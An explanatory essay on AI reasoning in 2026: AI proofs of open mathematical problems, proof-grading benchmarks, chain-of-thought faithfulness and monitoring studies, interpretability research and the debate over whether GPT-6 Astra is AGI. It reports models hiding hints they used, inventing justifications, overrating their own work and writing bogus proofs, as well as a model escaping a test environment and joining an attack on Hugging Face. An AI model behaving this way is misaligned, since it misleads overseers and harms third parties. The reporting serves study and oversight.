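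According to a count by Proof of Atlas, cited in *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the release included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what the papers have achieved.

An incorrect proof can look convincing, but that isn't enough to pass a computer check in Lean. In February, OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a project called First Proof. It thought that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and it initially believed a sixth was too, but later judged it to be wrong (OpenAI, 2026).

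### New answers from old ideas

A problem listed as open may already have a solution in a paper that few people have read. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. A model that finds one of those earlier solutions is useful but has not solved an open problem. A problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis is very unlikely to have a solution that mathematicians have overlooked.

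A new proof can also rely on recent ideas that its readers don't recognise. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems and said that none had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI corrected its statement. The mathematician Stephen Miller accused the company of effectively plagiarising his research on packing balls in high-dimensional space.

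Poor citation is a serious fault in a research paper, but it doesn't mean the proof was memorised. Mathematicians also build on each other's ideas, and somebody still has to see which ideas fit together and supply what is missing. Because solutions build on earlier work, the age of a problem is a poor guide to how much reasoning its solution took. A fifty-year-old problem might be fairly easy to solve if a paper published last year already contained most of the proof.

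Specialists can judge how original a proof is by working through it, as they have done with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Nobody can yet do the same for the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand all the arguments in the proof, so mathematicians know that it is correct but not how original it is.

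### Search and repeated attempts

If a computer can check proofs, an AI system can keep trying until it produces a correct one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A company that reported only the success would make an unreliable system look highly capable. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

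OpenAI disclosed more in October. It gave the total number of problems, about 4,000, and said that most of the results came from a single prompt. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of using its public models. But OpenAI didn't reveal which problems the model had failed to solve, or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims of success from a single prompt as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. That is a reasonable doubt about the model's efficiency, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

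Blind search can't explain the proofs either. If a proof has 50 steps and each step has ten plausible choices, there are 10^50 possible sequences, far too many to try. A system that finds the right one must be good at telling which steps are promising and noticing when it has gone wrong. Human mathematicians also try many approaches that fail, so searching is compatible with reasoning as long as something better than luck guides it.

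Search is most likely to work when a single example is enough to solve the problem, as when one counterexample disproves a conjecture, so such a result is weaker evidence of a general ability to reason. No single example could prove the Riemann hypothesis, though, because it is about infinitely many zeros.

Human guidance makes some results harder to interpret. Alpöge steered Claude towards certain approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, although he says it far surpassed him in the final stages. Epoch AI counts a problem in its own collection of unsolved problems as "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution because an author had said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. By this standard, OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do alone than the more famous proof.

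Open problems are also hard to use as a benchmark. Each one works only once, because later models may train on the published solution. There is no ordinary human score to compare with. The 9% success rate also depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose, and the same model could have scored 50% on an easier set.

### Fields without checkable answers

Mathematical proofs and ARC-AGI-3 games both let a system find out for certain whether it has succeeded. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, written before the results of the summer and autumn, argues that models reason well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and developers can give them exact feedback on their answers. Its contrasting claim that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject goes too far, since most people fail Wason's card puzzle but solve the same problem when it is about beer. The claim about models is better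 supported, because METR found that they did much worse on tasks that require judgment than on tasks a computer can score.

This could have two explanations. Models may have learned to reason in a way that depends on being able to check the answer, or they may reason equally well elsewhere but lack the knowledge and experience to judge what a good answer looks like. If a brilliant mathematician gave poor advice on a divorce, we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason. Success in mathematics doesn't show which explanation is correct.

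Even mathematics involves deciding which questions are worth asking, as well as solving problems. A model that works through a list of 4,000 problems set by other people hasn't had to make that decision. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter about AI companies' use of open problems to test their models. They warned that this could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding.

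Experiments that nobody has run yet could provide unseen answers outside mathematics. A model could predict how a new alloy will behave or whether a drug will work, and the result would later show whether it was right. Scientists would need many such predictions, recorded in advance, because a single one could be right by luck. No such test exists for questions like whether a court's decision was fair, because experts may still disagree after seeing all the evidence.

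## Can we observe how a model reaches its answer?

A correct answer to a new problem shows that the model didn't simply remember the answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. To find out, researchers have graded models' full solutions, read their chains of thought and examined the activity inside the networks. The results don't always agree, because a model can give a valid argument that isn't the one that led it to its answer.

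### Marking the whole solution

Most maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model gets full marks for a right number even if its argument is bad. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest school pupils, requires proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 contest, starting within hours of the problems' release. The four judges all had experience in their national olympiad teams or the final selection for them. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven points.

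The best model on the USAMO, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored less than 5%. On AIME, where only the final number counts, leading models were already doing about as well as top human contestants. Part of this gap is because USAMO problems are harder, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it came from bad reasoning.

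The judges' notes, which record the first serious error in each failed solution, are better evidence. The most common kind of error was flawed logic. OpenAI's o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it. Other models checked a pattern for a few small numbers and asserted that it always held. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

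Marking the steps can also reveal good reasoning behind a wrong answer. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards models for putting a single answer in a box.

Models improved very quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes later tests on the MathArena platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad. The table compares four models from that spring.

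| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it didn't claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points worse on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but a test that scored only final answers would not have shown such a difference.

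The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove false statements made by altering results from recent research papers. A model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.4, which was nearly perfect on the olympiad, produced supposed proofs for more than 60% of the false statements. Because a false statement has no valid proof, each of these contained at least one bad step that the model either missed or ignored. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model can write excellent proofs without reliably checking its own steps.

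Expert marking is slow, but AI graders were at first a poor substitute. In 2025, o3-mini gave its own olympiad solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9. A year later, a panel of three AI graders agreed with human graders on almost every solution. Individual AI graders were less reliable and overrated their own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave itself 85.7% instead of 74.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 58.9% instead of 47.0%.

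### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean won't accept a step just because a model labels it trivial, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose a researcher wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The statement is then trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of it. *Beyond Benchmarks* used AI to translate research results into Lean and had a human expert check every translation.

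A failure in Lean is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 proved only 17.1% of 41 research-level statements in Lean, yet it answered 74.1% of a separate set of research questions correctly. Some of the proofs may need thousands of lines of Lean code for mathematics that nobody has yet formalised, so a model might understand an argument and still be unable to write it in Lean.

Even a successful check doesn't show how the model found the proof. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions establish the theorem, but neither records the false starts and guesses that led to it. In principle, Block's look-up machine could also print a perfect proof. Unlike a bare answer, a checked proof shows that the model can produce a complete, valid argument, which rules out a lucky guess.

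### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer only if it is *faithful*, meaning that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from correctness. A pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out valid working has given a correct but unfaithful account.

Since nobody can directly see which process produced an answer, researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers C to a medical question. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the professor's opinion probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Only questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer count, so if it switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint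 on ten of them, its faithfulness rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team biased models by suggesting an answer or by arranging the worked examples in a pattern, such as always putting the right answer in the same position. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations didn't mention the suggestion or the pattern.

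In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

These percentages attracted a lot of attention, but they depend heavily on the details of the test. Here are four results for DeepSeek-R1.

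| Study | How it judged the chain of thought | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | An AI judge | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | Whether it described the hint's influence | 59% |
| Young, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, 2026 | Keywords, then a panel of three AI judges | 94.8% |

The last two rows are for the same set of responses. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made the model more likely to mention them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the hint's influence only 7% of the time. Comparing this figure with the reasoning model's is more informative than either number alone, because they tested both models the same way.

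Faithfulness is hard to measure largely because researchers must decide what counts as an admission. Suppose a chain of thought notes that the professor favours B and then argues for B from the medical facts. A keyword search counts this as faithful, but a judge who asks whether the argument *depended* on the professor may not. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) reports that models acknowledged the professor hint in 97.3% of cases according to the method that starts with keywords, but in 53.9% according to Claude. Among the five kinds of text hint, the professor hint had the highest rate by the first method and the second lowest by Claude's judgments. Young concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture.

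Models still differ widely when one judge assesses them all. Claude's ratings of the 12 openly available models in *Lie to Me* ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted its rating poorly.

In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the test and extended it to 30 models. Anthropic had stopped relying on the test, saying that its newer models hardly ever followed the hints. Redwood Research found that all 30 models still followed some hints and were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them. However, the companies behind most of the latest models show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which may have left out the hint.

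People who read only a model's answer see even less of how the model reached it. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it 93% of the time in its chain of thought and never in its final answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that many chains of thought that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful, meaning that they leave out some of the model's reasoning but don't make any up. Models mentioned the hints more often when they were allowed longer responses, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair criticism of the hint test, but it doesn't explain every failure. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found inconsistencies without planting any hints. For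 example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different justification each time. The model probably made up at least one of those justifications to support an answer it was going to give anyway.

### Steps the model can't do without

A hint like "the professor thinks it's B" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. On a harder task, the model may need its chain of thought to store intermediate results, just as most people need paper for long division. If so, the written steps should be more informative when the problem is hard.

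METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this with maths problems that models couldn't solve and clues that gave the answer indirectly. One clue was an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle, in which a donkey eats three inches of a piece of pasta, leaving eight. The model had to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add four to get 15. METR also measured how well each model could decode the clues without writing any steps.

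In 21,272 runs where the model needed written steps to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is more lenient than the hint test's, because a model that wrote out the pasta calculation but said it had seen the numbers in a dream would pass. Models were still unreliable by the stricter standard of admitting that they had used a clue.

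The lenient standard may be more useful for monitoring a model. METR gave the chains of thought to another AI model that couldn't see the clues. This monitor caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, presumably because a chain of thought that never really solves the problem looks suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

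Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models. The models often followed simple hints silently, without mentioning them in their reasoning. One of the harder hints said that the answer was the letter (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and points to C. The models rarely followed the harder hints, and when they did, they generally wrote out the calculation. The low rate of silent use doesn't prove that the models were being open, since they may have been unable or unwilling to decode the harder hints.

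Models also differ in which steps they need to write down. Most of the 11 models needed written steps for hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. These hints asked only for the remainder after dividing by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number, so the models may have used a shortcut. As models improve, they can probably do more without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI likewise found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

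A chain of thought can show things that an answer can't, such as which approach a model tried and where it went wrong. It is most trustworthy when the model needed it to get the answer, which researchers can check by making the model answer immediately.

### Looking inside the network

Developers can record every number that a network computes, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. *Interpretability* researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace how these patterns affect one another, and change them to see whether the output changes as expected.

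Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have used a stored, direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

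Inside the network, the researchers found activity representing "Texas" between the input and the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would have made no difference. The model had therefore made a two-step inference, but it wrote no chain of thought that could have shown this. The original answer could not have shown it either, because a direct link would have produced the same answer.

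The same research examined how the model added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from 6 + 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, say, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1.

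The model had learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, and had separately developed its own way of adding, so its explanation probably wasn't a lie in any ordinary sense. People also make mistakes about how their minds work. The example shows that a model's explanation can be clear, plausible and mathematically correct without describing what the model did.

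In another case, the researchers gave the model a hard maths problem with a wrong hint. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, they could see the model making up steps to agree with the user. With a hint test, researchers can only infer this from a change in the answer.

Test scores can't show whether a model has learned a method for adding two-digit numbers or has only memorised the answers, but evidence from inside the network can help. GPT-J, an older model, gets only 80.5% of these sums right. Yet a study described by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, found that it represents numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and uses this structure to add. That looks more like a general method than a table of answers, although the researchers don't yet know whether it works for numbers outside the range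 used in training.

### How much of a network can we explain?

These examples involve short, simple tasks, and Anthropic said in 2025 that even there its method revealed only part of what happened. Its interpretability team had long hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team was now focusing on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

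Some researchers are more optimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that large networks are much tidier than most researchers in the field had believed. In a preliminary check of one model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but doesn't think it means researchers will soon understand networks fully. Knowing what most neurons represent would help a great deal, but researchers would still have to work out how huge numbers of them combine to produce a long proof.

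Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and it trains Claude itself to produce some of these translations. Lindsey reports that the company now uses such tools to monitor its working models, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. The problem of faithfulness also applies to these translations, which could be fluent but wrong. Researchers can test a translation as they tested the Texas example, by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

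Researchers may not need a complete explanation of a model to judge whether it reasoned in a particular case. In the Dallas experiment, they settled a narrow question about one inference even though most of the network remained unexplained. They could ask similar questions about harder problems, such as whether a model checked a condition before relying on it. For now, they can answer such questions about only a small part of what a model does on a long task, so evidence about how models reach their most impressive solutions still comes mainly from what the models write.

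## Does any existing system count as AGI?

In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model. Neither named a test that the model had passed. Astra was exceptionally good at mathematics and unfamiliar games but much less reliable at office work, so whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition.

### The September claims

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he wasn't sure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would qualify,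 but he expected to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with one of them. Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World.

Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch, his own chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was blunter than Brockman. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without explaining what he meant. In March he had defined AGI as an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion, even if the company was short-lived. He thought 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia. As Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), the analyst Gil Luria considered even the billion-dollar company hypothetical until somebody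 uses AI to build one.

Huang also had a commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He could still be right, but he gave no evidence for his claim.

### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time. The Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, says that there is no generally accepted test and that neither Brockman nor Huang specified one. (The Next Web thinks Brockman was using OpenAI's own definition. In the Stratechery interview, though, he said that people have their own definitions and called AGI "this blurry thing".)

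Some of the older proposed tests require a physical body. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For two others, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relies on results from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers can't account for. The Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

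Astra's available scores were uneven. It got 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a multi-step workflow.

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The Society uses this case to distinguish the combined abilities of a company's models from the abilities of a single model. A claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do.

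### Seven definitions applied to Astra

The table includes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would take success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Handles software, mathematics, tax forms, circuit boards and legal documents | Yes |
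| Can create a $1 billion company (Huang, March 2026) | No known case | Not shown |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 59.3% on realistic office tasks; reliability falls quickly on longer ones | Probably not |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Excellent at mathematics; doesn't seem to carry what it learns from one task to the next | Probably not |
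| Beats the median adult on all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties | Good tests were scarce for five of them in March 2026 | Undecided |
| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Needed fewer actions than people in most levels of unfamiliar games; amount of earlier practice unknown | Undecided outside games |
| At least eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Marcus's own estimate is one or two | Probably not |

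The office score alone doesn't show whether the system meets the economic definition, which requires a comparison with people. A system that completes 59% of a set of tasks could be better or worse than a typical office worker, depending on how many the worker would complete. GDPval, OpenAI's test of occupational tasks, might have helped, but Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* notes that the launch provided no single GDPval score that would decide the question.

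Poor reliability is better evidence that existing systems are not AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) gives Astra's independent working time as 12 hours at a 50% success rate but 70 minutes at 80%. If these are time horizons of the kind METR measures, the curve through them gives about 18 minutes at 90%. Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. Many human shopkeepers lose money too, but few employers would trust someone with that record to run a business.

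More recent models don't seem to have closed the gap, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test.

Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with one clear weakness is not AGI. Memory may still be such a weakness, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Huxiu reports that Astra can invent its own notation in an unfamiliar environment, more efficiently than the median person, but then discards it and can't build on it in later tasks. Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a system remembers by changing the model or by writing notes, and says that notes have worked surprisingly well. If he is right, better software around the model might be enough to fix this weakness.

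For Google DeepMind's faculties, the median is only a natural place to draw the line, since Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark.

On learning, Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 games are impressive, but Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and still learn and reason much better. Astra clearly fails this stricter standard, but it would be an odd requirement for *human-level* intelligence, since no person could meet it either.

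The ten tasks have a similar problem. Roytburg presents them as a way of making "a well-educated adult" concrete, but while mastering a new video game within hours or laughing at the right moments in a film fits that description, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay does not. The list's advantages are that it covers very different activities and that Marcus and Brundage chose them before Astra existed. Still, a system could fail it and be as capable as most educated people. The estimate of one or two tasks, which Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports, is also Marcus's judgment three days after the launch, not the result of a trial.

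### The case that AGI already exists

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived well before Astra. Chen and colleagues argued this in a *Nature* essay in February 2026. A reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says such claims usually rest on strong benchmark results, fluency in many subjects and, in some cases, correct solutions to open mathematical problems. The mathematical evidence has since become much stronger. The physicist who coined the term "AGI" has also said that it is already here, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

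Agüera y Arcas argues that language models in particular should count as AGI. Predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task sounds narrow. People can also ask a model for almost anything in words, and the model can use other software for tasks it does poorly. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can gain a much broader range of abilities.

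One objection is that language and thought are separate in people. Some people with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not cleanly separated in language models. That may be true, but it only helps to explain why the models can do so many kinds of task. It doesn't show that they do each one well enough, which is what most of his critics dispute.

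Another argument is that if AGI means human-level ability, the test shouldn't demand things that hardly any human can do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of setting such a test. Marcus helped to develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, but in September he used the list of ten tasks instead, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the list, but Astra probably falls short of the easier definition too.

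### The case that it doesn't

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have two main objections. One is that AGI originally meant flexible, dependable competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that people have since weakened the term to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work. The other is that increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation is not the same as intelligence.

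Their history is selective. Gubrud defined AGI by useful work in 1997, so that definition is not a recent dilution of the term. They also cite Legg and Hutter, under whose formula a statistical approximation that did well across the full range of environments would be highly intelligent. Their stronger argument is that benchmarks cover too little of that range to support a claim about all of it. Marcus made a similar point about Astra. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but saw no evidence of the general abilities that AGI requires.

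Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, though it does them faster. That doesn't make it AGI, because a system could do many of the things he can do and still be unable to do others. He thinks Astra lacks a creative spark.

The economist Basil Halperin, who also denies that AGI has arrived, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience is weak evidence about Astra, which was better at operating computers. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

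### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the question matters much less than either side supposes. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, because nothing has to happen when a system crosses the line. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion clearly showed that it worked and which affected the war within weeks. AI can change the economy only after businesses have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. If AGI matters because of its effects, people can recognise it only in retrospect.

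Financial market data fit this view fairly well. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little to that rise. Long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around earlier major model releases. Investors may be wrong, and their growth expectations don't measure what a model can do.

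The usual argument for thresholds is that contracts, laws and safety plans need them, even if nothing dramatic happens when a system crosses them. Contracts are no longer a good example, since OpenAI and Microsoft have stopped tying payments to AGI. The September claims also had little legal effect. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of models before release is voluntary and that Europe has no such check. The American bills that define AGI or superintelligence would need a workable threshold if they became law.

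A stronger reply is that safety planning can't wait for a model to be widely adopted. Astra was the first model to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. During testing, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users from the start, without waiting to see how widely businesses adopted it. In July, another OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Slow adoption may delay the economic benefits of AI, but it didn't prevent that attack.

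Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's abilities from the power people give it, and would control dangerous systems by limiting that power. The July attack shows how hard that can be, because the model obtained access that its developer hadn't meant to give it. But the threshold that mattered for Astra concerned hacking, and a system could cross it without meeting any definition in the table. The attack is therefore a good argument for having thresholds, but not for making AGI one of them.

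### Disagreements about words and about facts

Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree about everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas cares mainly about breadth and Goertzel also wants creativity. No experiment could settle that disagreement, or whether "human-level" means an average adult or a leading expert, or whether a system should get less credit because it learned from most of the internet. Both sides accept that AI is uneven. Brockman himself called the technology "very jagged" in the spring, superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some basic ones.

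Other disagreements are about facts that people could test. Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two of his ten tasks, and independent judges could test it on all ten. Researchers could check whether its skill at learning games carries over to learning a job, and whether it does better in its second month on the job than in its first. Brockman said in the spring that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, while Halperin needed three hours to get one simple task done. An employer could compare Astra with newly hired clerks over six months, counting the work each finished and the hours managers spent supervising them.
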